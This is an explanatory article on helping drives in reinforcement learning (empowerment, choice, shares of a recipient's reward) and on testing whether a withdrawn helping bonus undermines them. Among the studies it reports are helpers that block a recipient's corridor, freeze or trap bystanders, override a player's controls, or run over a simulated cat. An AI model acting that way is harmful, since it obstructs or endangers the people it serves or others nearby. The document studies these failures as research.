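# Built-in helping rewards in reinforcement learning, and what happens when a bonus for helping is added and withdrawn

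## The question and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. In most applications the reward measures progress on a task, such as the score in a video game. Some researchers instead compute it from how another agent fares, which can produce an agent that helps. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes experiments with this approach in several small simulated worlds. In one, a door stood between a second agent and an apple. Only the helper could work the door's switch, and the door stayed open only while the helper stood there. The helper got no reward for the apple. Its reward grew with the number or variety of states that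 the second agent could reach, which an open door increases. Across three environments, these helpers matched agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases did better.

Suppose a household robot is built on the same principle. Its reward rises when the person it lives with can move freely through the house, so it opens doors for her. For one month, the manufacturer adds a bonus for every door the robot opens, then withdraws it. Does the robot still open doors as it did before the bonus?

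Toddlers whom experimenters had rewarded for helping later helped less than toddlers who had received nothing. Psychologists call this the undermining effect, or overjustification. After a reward for an activity stops, people do less of it than if nobody had ever rewarded them. This result makes the question worth asking, even though the obvious answer is yes because the original reward is the same as before the month began.

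A few names will keep the parts of the robot's situation separate. The robot is the helper and the person is the recipient. The drive is the built-in part of the helper's reward, which depends on the recipient's situation and which nobody pays. The extra reward per door is a helping bonus: a designer or the recipient attaches it to acts of helping, and can take it away again. A combination rule turns drive and bonus into the one number from which the helper learns. (For built-in and task rewards in general, the usual rule is a weighted sum, according to Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*; with constant weights, that is a fixed sum.)

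### How the helper learns

At each step the agent is in some state, which for the robot includes where it stands, where the person stands and which doors are shut. The agent takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning a handle. The environment then moves to a new state and supplies a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule to get more reward.

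The goal is to earn more reward over the long run, since the robot may have to cross a whole room, earning nothing, before it reaches a handle. Algorithms therefore work with the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards in which a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, as Yuan (2022) points out in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Distant rewards count more as $\gamma$ gets closer to 1.

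The agent cannot know its return in advance, so many algorithms keep a value estimate, written $Q(s,a)$: a running guess at the return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well from then on. Q-learning, one of the best-known algorithms, corrects this guess after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

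Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and the maximum is the highest value estimate among the actions available there. The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had estimated. The step size $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate, so with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, each experience closes a tenth of the gap.

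Yuan adds that Q-learning is guaranteed to reach correct values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. This condition is important after a bonus for helping is withdrawn, because once the agent stops trying an action, its estimate for that action no longer changes.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" means different things in computer science and psychology, so psychologists' warning that payment can undermine "intrinsic motivation" does not automatically apply to a robot with a built-in reward, even though computer scientists often call that reward "intrinsic".

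In psychology it concerns why somebody does something. The standard definition, by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, is doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, illustrate it with homework. A child who does his homework to escape punishment has an extrinsic motive, and the pressure comes from his parents. A child who does it because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of has nobody pressing him. His motive is entirely his own, and it is still extrinsic, because the homework serves a separate end. Only the child who does his sums for fun is intrinsically motivated. (Real children may of course do it for the grade and the fun at once.)

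In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" usually describes where a reward comes from, but usage is loose. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reserves the word for rewards computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines intrinsic reward as reward that the learner assigns to its own experience, but also includes the points a language model earns for putting its answer between the right tags. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) applies the label to prosocial rewards that designers add to a game's own payoffs. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) even treats a reward for social standing as intrinsic, although a good reputation is clearly an outcome separable from the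 activity that earns it.

The label "intrinsic" cannot be used to distinguish a drive from a bonus, because its usage varies. The manufacturer's payment per door would be an intrinsic reward under the looser of these usages. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines extrinsic rewards as incentives from outside, such as goals set by supervisors or employers, so the same payment would be extrinsic under its definition.

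Hunger is hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. It arises inside the body, but an animal looks for food to restore its energy, which is a separable outcome, so Aubret and colleagues class hunger as internal but extrinsic. Reinforcement learning researchers routinely build rewards that closely resemble hunger and call them intrinsic. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), for example, an agent has four artificial needs, each a number between 0 and 1. The needs can grow with every step, and certain events, such as picking up an object, relieve them. The agent's reward, which is labelled intrinsic, is the drop in a weighted sum of the squared needs.

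Oudeyer and Kaplan, following the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, propose that a motive is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information regardless of what they mean. Curiosity meets this test because the surprise can be about anything, while hunger fails it because the measure has to concern energy. A helping drive seems to fail for the same reason as hunger, since it has to concern the recipient in particular. A robot that maximised the vacuum cleaner's freedom of movement, for example, would not be helping anyone. *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* reports another criterion, from the psychologist Gianluca Baldassarre, which ties extrinsic motives to the needs of one's own body and intrinsic ones to the state of one's own skills and knowledge. A helping drive depends on someone else's situation, so it does not obviously fit either description.

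Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. In his account, the rewards we call extrinsic, such as eating, have a short and direct link to evolutionary success, while the link from play or exploration is long and uncertain. He also observes that every reward signal arises inside the organism. A pat on the head comes from outside, but the brain turns it into a signal the animal can learn from. Similarly, the robot's payment and drive both end up as numbers in one internal channel.

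So the two literatures' use of the same adjective does not show that the undermining effect carries over to artificial helpers. A withdrawn bonus can do lasting damage only if something in the helper's reward or learning causes it, and we should be able to identify that cause.

### A drive and a paid habit

The drive is part of the reward function, the formula that produces $r$. The helper's learning is stored separately, in its value estimates or its policy. A robot with no drive can therefore open doors for a while because it was once rewarded for doing so.

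Suppose, for example, that such a robot earns a bonus of 5 for opening a door and a reward of 1 for charging its battery instead. Treat each door as a separate episode, so that the term for the next state drops out of the update. After a long month with the bonus, the robot's estimate for opening is 5. The bonus then stops, and opening earns nothing. With a step size of 0.1, each door opened reduces the estimate by a tenth, first to 4.5, then to 4.05. If the robot always picks the action with the higher estimate, it opens sixteen doors without a bonus before the estimate for opening falls below the estimate for charging. If the manufacturer had switched off learning on the last day of the month, the robot would keep opening doors indefinitely.

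Another robot is identical except that it has a drive worth 2 per door. Its estimate also falls, but towards 2, so it never drops below the value of charging. For sixteen doors, an observer could not tell the two robots apart.

Barto describes secondary reinforcers, things that became rewarding only because they predicted some primary reward such as food. They stop being rewarding unless the animal meets the pairing again from time to time. The chance to explore stays rewarding without any such pairing, which psychologists took as evidence that curiosity is built in. Persistence can therefore be a sign of a drive, but it can equally be a sign of habit. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard laboratory distinction, in which purposive actions stop once their outcome loses its value and habits continue. If a helper still opens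 doors a day after its last bonus, that is weak evidence for either a drive or a habit.

### The add-and-remove test

The add-and-remove test addresses the question about the robot with an experiment in three phases. The helper first learns with its drive alone until its behaviour settles. The designer then adds a helping bonus for a fixed period. In the last phase, the designer withdraws the bonus, lets the helper go on learning, and keeps counting. A control helper, identical at the start, trains for just as long in the same surroundings but never receives the bonus. The test's result is the difference between the two helpers in the last phase.

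Undermining means that the helper helps less after the bonus ends than a control that never received it. Comparing the helper only with its own earlier behavior can miss this. Suppose it opens 60 doors out of 100 before a month-long bonus, 95 during it and 70 afterwards. If the control has meanwhile improved to 80 through practice alone, the bonus has reduced helping by ten doors, even though the helper opens more than it did at the start. The fall from 95 to 70 is no evidence of harm, since a helper that learns from reward should do less of something once it earns less for it.

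No published experiment seems to have run this test on a helper whose drive concerns another agent, but two studies come close. Mao and colleagues give the example of a charity volunteer who may only be trying to impress a date. They note that one could find out by sending the date to work elsewhere, which would amount to withdrawing a bonus. Their experiment instead varied how much of a sacrifice helping required. A tall agent could pick fruit that a short agent couldn't reach, and the researchers widened a stretch of desert to make helping a greater sacrifice. As the sacrifice grew, agents whose training reward included regard for others changed their behaviour less than more self-interested agents did.

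In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) simulated a helper whose internal state was affected by a partner's distress, and the helper fetched food and passed it on. When he removed this drive by cutting the connection between the partner's distress and the helper's state, the helping stopped. A sham intervention did not stop it. This is good evidence that the drive produced the help in his simulation, but it doesn't show what a bonus would have done to the drive.

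### What "intact" can mean

Suppose somebody runs the test and asks whether the drive came through intact. The answer depends on what they inspect.

They might inspect the formula. This is easy with a machine, because they can present the same situation before and after the month with the bonus and check whether the drive gives the same number. But a drive can pass this check and still have lost its influence on choice, if the combination rule lowered the drive's weight while the bonus was running and never raised it again. To measure that influence, they have to see how much other reward the helper will give up for the recipient's sake, much as Mao and colleagues did with their desert.

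Or they might count doors. Behaviour is what the recipient notices, and it is also the least reliable guide to the other two. The robot without any drive opened sixteen doors. The opposite error is just as easy to make. Perhaps the person had left her doors ajar by the time the payment ended, so that there was less for the robot to do. Its drive could then have the same formula and the same influence as ever, and the count would still be lower. (A control robot in a house of its own, with the doors shut, would make this look like undermining.)

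Researchers can't inspect a child's reward function directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour. With an artificial helper, they can check all three separately.

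## Rewarding the helper for what the recipient is able to do

The household robot's designer has to define its drive before anyone can test whether a month of bonuses has changed it. The drive rises with the recipient's freedom of movement, so the designer needs a measure of that freedom. The best-known candidate is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 for agents acting alone. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the state it ends up in.

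### Empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for Assistance via Empowerment), define the empowerment of a state $s$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}\mid s)} \left[ H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid \vec{A}, s) \right]$$

Here $\vec{A}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the state after the last of them. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions settle which one occurred. The first term is an onlooker's uncertainty about where the person will end up, and the second is what remains of it once the onlooker knows which actions she took. The difference, called mutual information, is how much her actions reveal about the result. The maximum runs over every way she might choose her actions. It serves only to score the state, and she doesn't have to behave that way. (Information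 theorists call such a maximum a channel capacity, and use it to work out how much data a telephone line can carry.)

Suppose the door is shut and the recipient can reach two cells. Her moves fully determine where she ends up, so the second term is zero, and the first is largest when both cells are equally likely. Her empowerment is therefore $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. With the door open, she can reach eight cells, so her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If a robot's reward at each step is her empowerment, it receives 2 more per step with the door open, which is its only incentive to open it.

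Because of the logarithm, this drive is strongest when the recipient has the fewest cells. Going from two cells to three adds 0.58 bits, while going from eight to nine adds only 0.17.

The second term matters when chance affects where she ends up. If the floor beyond the door is so slippery that she slides to one of the eight cells at random, whatever she does, an onlooker would still be 3 bits uncertain about where she will end up, but knowing her actions would not reduce that uncertainty. Her empowerment there is zero, because empowerment counts only the variety she controls.

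### Adding empowerment to a helper's reward

Du and colleagues turned this measure into a reward for a helper:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers the robot's other duties, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ is a constant. The combined reward is a fixed sum that adds the drive to these duties and contains no helping bonus.

Earlier assistants mostly tried to work out the person's goal and then pursue it. A helper that maximises empowerment doesn't need to guess the goal. If heavy objects block a corridor, it clears a path and the person decides where to walk. It is also not rewarded for opening doors that give the person no new options. In one illustration, a person faces four doors, one of which is too small for her, while two others lead to the same place. Opening the fourth door and one of the two that lead to the same place gives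 her as much empowerment as opening all four.

One test of the idea used a small grid, where a simulated person tried to walk to a goal and a helper could move blocks too heavy for her. The helper couldn't see the goal. It sampled 1,000 possible futures from a position and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In the harder setting, the person began in the centre with a block on each side.

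With the empowerment helper, the person reached her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. A helper that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, also succeeded every time and needed only 2.57 steps. Its success rate fell to 50% when it had to treat every cell as a possible goal, and to 55% when neither of its two candidates was correct. In the failed trials, the helper had put a block on top of the true goal, and the person waited beside it until time ran out, which gave the helper no further clue. An empowerment helper would move that block because doing so gives her more room. It is therefore slower than a helper that infers the goal correctly, but it protects the person from a helper that is confidently wrong about what she wants.

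Du and colleagues then tried the method with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft by firing its thrusters. A copilot program shared the controls and could replace the player's input when its own value estimate for that input was too low. Exact empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so the program simulated ten random futures from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions as a rough substitute. They treated a wide spread as a sign of many options.

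Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot that had this term in its reward and 50 with one that didn't. Both copilots also earned reward for successful landings. The success rate was 33% with the term and 17% without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Players also said the copilot with the term made the game easier. They reported more control over the lander with it, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. The evidence that people landed better is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they felt more in control, even though control is what the term is supposed to measure.

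Whether the drive helped the player also depended on its weight, $c$. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 in simulation and settled on 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept the lander's options open indefinitely but never landed it.

### Choice

A household robot has no simulator of the house and its occupant from which to sample a thousand futures. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that a helper could estimate just by watching, and called it choice. They defined three versions:

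- Discrete choice is the number of states that the recipient has some chance of being in after $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, $H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$, so it also takes account of how likely each state is.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the recipient's next action, $H(\pi(a \mid s_t))$, where $\pi$ is her policy. It equals entropic choice one step ahead if every action leads to a different state and chance plays no part.

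Entropic choice depends on what the recipient tends to do as well as what she could do. Suppose the door is open and she is equally likely to end up in each of the eight cells. Her entropic choice is 3 bits, the same as her empowerment. If she is hungry and ends up in the kitchen cell 93% of the time and in each of the others 1% of the time, her entropic choice drops to 0.56 bits, although the door is still open and her empowerment is still 3 bits. The formula therefore implies that a helper rewarded for entropic choice would earn more reward with an indecisive recipient.

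Choice also includes variety that the recipient doesn't control, such as sliding on the slippery floor. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that entropic choice and empowerment are equal if the environment is deterministic and empowerment is calculated with the recipient's actual policy instead of the one that maximizes it.

Another difficulty comes from having two agents in one world. The state includes the helper's own position, so a helper rewarded for variety in future states could earn reward by wandering about. If it drifted at random among four positions, it would add 2 bits to the entropy and leave the recipient no better off. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by conditioning the estimate on the helper's own actions:

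$$EC(s_t) = H(S_{t+n} \mid A_{\text{helper}}, s_t) = H(S_{t+n}, A_{\text{helper}} \mid s_t) - H(A_{\text{helper}} \mid s_t)$$

The subtraction removes the variety that the helper's actions introduce. Once an onlooker knows where the helper went, only the recipient's movements remain uncertain.

Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on a theorem by Alexander Turner and others to explain why more choice should help somebody whose goal is unknown. The theorem compares two actions that each lead to a different set of future states. If the smaller set resembles part of the larger, the action that leads to the larger set is best for most possible goals. This result is about goals on average, so it doesn't guarantee that more choice will help the person in the house.

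### When more choice means blocking the way

The door experiment from the previous section worked only with certain horizons and discount factors. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the recipient and froze its policy, then trained the helper with a horizon $n$ of 1, 3 or 12 steps and a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7. Helpers that looked far ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards learned to stand on the switch. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, the helper did nothing useful and the recipient never got the apple, because opening a door several cells away doesn't change where the recipient can be one step later.

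In a second layout, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. The recipient needed no help as long as the helper kept out of the way. Some of the short-horizon helpers instead stood in the entrance and stayed there, blocking the recipient.

On open floor, the recipient can move in four directions or stay put, so she has five options at each step. She has three in a narrow corridor and two at its closed end. A helper that counts her options one step ahead, and also gives weight to later steps, therefore earns more if she never enters the corridor. Its reward doesn't take the apple into account. A horizon of 12 steps covered the whole grid, so the corridor's cells counted among the places she could reach, and blocking it would have reduced her choice. With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the helper kept its distance.

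The blocking helper obstructed because its drive rewarded obstruction, not because the drive or its learning had failed. A researcher testing whether a bonus damages helping should therefore make sure that the drive produces help in the first phase of the test.

Du and colleagues' method was more sensitive to the choice of horizon in these two layouts. When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran it with every horizon from 1 to 12, the helper opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the estimate Du and colleagues used in practice mixes the helper's own options with the recipient's.

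In larger environments, the experiments used immediate choice, which takes little compute. In one, a foraging game, two agents get an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same moment. With a partner that moved at random, the recipient had 19.1% of the maximum immediate choice and a normalised reward of 4.0%. With a partner trained to cooperate, the figures were 55.3% and 94.3%. Immediate choice therefore tracked success closely in this game, although its calculation never used the apples' value. A new helper rewarded only for the recipient's immediate choice eventually performed about as well as one that received the recipient's own reward.

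In the other large environment, a game of tag, three helpers protected a recipient from three pursuers. Helpers rewarded for how much choice the recipient had did better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is probably because the shared reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the recipient, whereas the reward for choice gave helpers something to learn from at every step. So the result doesn't show that choice better captures what the recipient wanted.

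In another task, which involved no movement, the helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers with different tastes. When the helper distributed resources at random, about 34% of the consumers' attempts to consume something failed. Helpers rewarded for choice reduced this to between 7% and 8%, as did a helper that knew the consumers' preferences.

### A learned measure, and how far it tracks what people want

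Counting or sampling future states becomes impractical in large environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate the quantity with neural networks instead. They drop the maximum from the formula and measure how much information the recipient's actions carry under her actual policy. They call this effective empowerment.

Their method is contrastive: it trains networks to pick a true match out of a batch of false ones. One network is given the current situation and both agents' actions, and learns to pick out the future state that followed. A second does the same without the recipient's action. The helper's reward is the first network's match score for the future that occurred, minus the second's. If blocks wall the recipient in, knowing her action hardly improves the prediction, so the reward is low. The reward is higher when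 she is free to go anywhere, because knowing her action then improves the prediction a great deal.

On the original two-block grid, the new method reached about the same reward as the older one but learned more slowly. With more blocks, the older method did worse than a helper acting at random. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a cooking game in which the helper passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, their helper scored 91, a random helper 69 and the older method 5. In a ring-shaped kitchen the gap was small, with their helper scoring 8.4 and the random helper 6.0. The random helper's scores show that much of the success in these kitchens did not come from the drive. Myers and colleagues did not test their method with real people.

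They do offer a proof that links effective empowerment to what the recipient wants. For a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the reward that the recipient obtains on average over all the goals she might have, and $\beta$ describes how consistently she picks better actions over worse ones. High effective empowerment thus guarantees a minimum average reward. But the proof assumes that she can eventually reach every state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all of them.

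Empowerment counts every outcome a person can bring about, but her real goals concern only some of them. Suppose a robot can either open the door or hand the recipient a remote control for ten lamps. The lamps have 1,024 on-off patterns, so if she can set them all within the horizon, the remote control is worth 10 bits. The door is worth 2 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment should therefore hand her the remote control and leave her in the room. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this problem has no upper limit. Such a helper can prefer giving a person unlimited influence over things nobody cares about to letting her attain every goal she might have.

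They compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that starts from a list of possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

$C_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if she pursued it, ignoring discounting, and the exponent $\zeta$ determines how strongly the measure favours a few reliable goals over many uncertain ones. If the goals are the eight cells of floor, the measure is 1 with the door shut and 3 with it open, as before. The lamps add nothing because no goal on the list involves them. However, somebody has to draw up the list, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a helper can exploit this measure too if it can influence which goals are included.

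Some goals involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that tried to keep the family's options open would be working against them.

### Other people in the house

All these measures concern one recipient. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the helper was not supposed to serve. They generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of helper ability. In each layout, they rewarded one helper for the recipient's empowerment and trained another to infer the recipient's goal and pursue it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with each helper than with one that acted at random.

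| What the helper could do | Rewarded for the recipient's empowerment | Rewarded for the recipient's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of helper differed significantly only in the last two rows. The 96% figure is for helpers that inferred goals, many of which would have learned to freeze the bystander whenever it might get in the recipient's way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment helpers had less reason to do this because their calculation assumed that the bystander moved at random.

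The empowerment helpers harmed bystanders in other ways. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. Others left the bystander shut in a corner because the recipient had no use for that corner. Yang and colleagues count any loss of empowerment, however small, so these percentages measure how often bystanders lost control, not how much they lost. The layouts were also deliberately tight, with boxes hemming in the recipient at the start.

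The obvious remedy is to reward the helper for the sum of the recipient's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where a helper rewarded only for the recipient's empowerment had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the recipient's reward fell. Somebody therefore has to decide how much weight each person gets, because the empowerment measure doesn't determine it.

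### Language models

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. When the next lines are easy to predict, writing them gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

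Their procedure cuts off an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the actual continuation is. The assistant then trains on the longest stretch of that continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. The threshold was about 80% in the simulated tests. In the study with people it was about 6%, which allows much longer suggestions. Another language model, standing in for human programmers, wrote the training programs.

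In simulation, the share of problems solved with an assistant trained this way was more than double the share solved with the strongest alternative. In the study, 18 programmers each tried it and an untrained assistant that could suggest at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, and 78% said they preferred the trained one. The programmers accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained assistant's. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long, so the programmers may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less.

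This method uses the empowerment measure to select the training text before training starts, and the assistant then learns to imitate that text. Despite the method's name, the assistant receives no empowerment reward, so it learns to stop at decisions as a habit, without a drive to do so.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests building empowerment into the scores used to train assistants, which would come closer to a drive. The study found that preference models, the learned scoring systems that companies use for this training, did not strongly favour answers that take decisions away from the user. But training on ratings may not reliably reduce such answers either, because ratings mostly capture whether a user is satisfied at that moment.

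### What the drive is computed from

Whether a month of bonuses could change the number that one of these drives assigns to the same situation depends on where the designer gets that number.

Du and colleagues and Yang and colleagues score what the recipient is able to do using a simulator in which the agents move at random. Apart from sampling error, the same situation always receives the same score, regardless of what the helper has learned. A bonus can therefore change the helper's behavior without changing the built-in reward for any given situation.

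In the foraging and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the drive directly from the recipient's policy, which was frozen, so the drive was fixed too. A human recipient, though, might get used to the robot's help during the month and begin to walk through the house differently, and her immediate choice in the same hallway would then change.

In their grid experiments, the helper instead kept a running table of how often one state had followed another for each position it might occupy. It therefore learned what the switch does for the recipient from its own experience of standing on the switch. The networks of Myers and colleagues depend even more on experience, because they are continually trained on what the helper and recipient have recently done together. In both designs, a bonus that changes the helper's behaviour also changes the data on which its drive to help is based.

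Exact empowerment has a similar weakness, because the recipient's empowerment depends on the robot's policy. For an agent on its own, Belikov describes empowerment as a property of the state, the available actions and how the world works, not of the agent's policy. But the robot is part of the recipient's world, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate her empowerment for a given robot policy. A shut door hardly limits where she can go if the robot reliably opens any door she walks up to, but the same door lowers her empowerment by 2 bits if the robot has stopped doing so.

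## Rewarding the helper for the recipient's success or well-being

A drive based on empowerment doesn't require a guess about what the recipient wants, so it can give the robot more reward for providing a remote control for ten lamps than for opening a door. A designer can instead base the drive on the recipient's actual success or well-being, such as whether she reaches the kitchen or how hungry she is. The designer must then decide how much weight to give this against the robot's own costs, and how the robot will find out what counts as success for her.

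### A share of the recipient's reward

If the helper knows the recipient's goal, the simplest drive is her reward multiplied by a constant. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, define the reward of a helping agent as

$$R_{\text{helper}} = \rho\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{recipient}}\right] - c$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the helper's action and $\rho$ is the weight on the recipient's reward. That reward appears as an expectation because the helper has to predict what the recipient will do. A positive weight makes the helper assist the recipient, and a negative one makes it hinder her.

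The weight determines how much cost the helper will bear. In Ullman and colleagues' model, a move costs 1 and staying put costs 0.1, so each step for the recipient's sake costs an extra 0.9. Suppose an open door would let the recipient collect a single reward of 1 that she would otherwise miss. Ignoring discounting, a helper with a weight of 1 will walk one step to the door but not two. With a weight of 9, the highest they considered, it will walk nine steps and would break even at ten.

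The recipient's chance of success matters in the same way. If she has only a 5% chance of getting the reward even with the door open, helping her is worth 0.45 to a helper that gives her reward a weight of 9, which is less than the penalty for a single step. However, as Ullman and colleagues point out, people often help somebody towards a goal they think that person is very unlikely to reach.

Their experiment tested whether the formula matches what people recognise as help. They showed 20 adults short animations of a large and a small agent in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one and, in some scenes, a boulder. Viewers judged whether the large agent was heading for the flower or the tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. A computer model inferred the goal that best explained the same movements. Across 96 clips, its estimates of helping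 had a correlation of 0.86 with the viewers' judgments, compared with 0.67 for a model that used only visual cues such as distances.

In one case, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large agent pushed it one step closer and then went to the tree. Viewers saw this as help, but the model did not classify it that way because the small agent would have reached the flower anyway and the large agent could have skipped the trip.

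Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, used a similar formula to control simulated robots. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) Each robot also had a goal of its own:

$$R_i = r_i + \chi\, \tilde{R}_j - c$$

The first term is the reward for robot $i$'s own goal, $\tilde{R}_j$ is its estimate of the other robot's reward, and $\chi$ is the weight. The robots moved watering cans to a flower or a tree on a ten-by-ten grid, and $\chi$ ranged from −2 to 2. At a weight of 0.5, a robot's own goal counted twice as much as the other robot's, so the robot was less likely to help when helping took more time or energy.

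In one scenario in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, a red robot with a weight of 2 moved a yellow robot's watering can towards the tree the yellow robot was supposed to water. At first, the yellow robot's model of other agents left out social goals, and the yellow robot only followed the red one around. With social goals in its model, it worked out where the red robot was going and met it there. Whether help succeeds can therefore depend on the recipient recognising it, even when the helper's weight stays the same.

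If the program doesn't store the weight as a number, a tester has to infer it from behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) sets out this problem for groups of agents, each with an altruism level between −1 and 1. An agent at 0 ignores the others' welfare, and an agent at 1 values it as much as its own. In the model, an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, which would be a poor assumption for a robot built to serve one person.

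All these formulas need the recipient's reward, or at least an estimate of it. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, let the helper use its own experience as a stand-in. The helper learns an ordinary value estimate for itself. At each step it also constructs an imaginary state in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and looks up how good that state would be for itself. It then chooses its actions with a second value estimate, which it trains towards the target

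$$y_{\text{emp}} = \beta\, y_{\text{self}} + (1-\beta)\, y_{\text{swap}}$$

where $\beta$ is its selfishness. At $\beta = 1$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and at $\beta = 0$ only the other agent's imagined prospects count.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in working order. When the two collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed cat left the room, and since the cat was the only danger, a selfish robot gained by running it over. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, and although they learned more slowly, they eventually survived without harming it. They had no reward for the cat's safety and instead generalised from what collisions had done to them.

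In another test, a robot and a human collected batteries. Each one's first battery was worth 1 to them, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. If the robot has three batteries and the human has none, the next is worth 0.7 to the robot and 1 to the human. At a selfishness of 0.5, the robot weights its own gain at 0.35 and the human's at 0.5, so it leaves the battery. At 0.75, the weighted gains are 0.525 and 0.25, so it takes the battery, and it will keep taking them until it has seven if the human still has none. In the simulations, a selfishness of 0.5 gave the most equal division, while at 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

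The method goes wrong when the recipient wants different things from the helper. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for plugging itself into the wall. Judging by its own experience, it would conclude that a cat should be plugged in too. They suggest that a helper may need to learn what the other agent is rewarded for.

### Inferring what the recipient wants

Hadfield-Menell et al. (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this problem as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot share one reward function, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, so the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values.

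The robot doesn't need a separate reward for learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the shared reward already gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach. A robot that doesn't know where the human is going will open the wrong doors and earn less reward.

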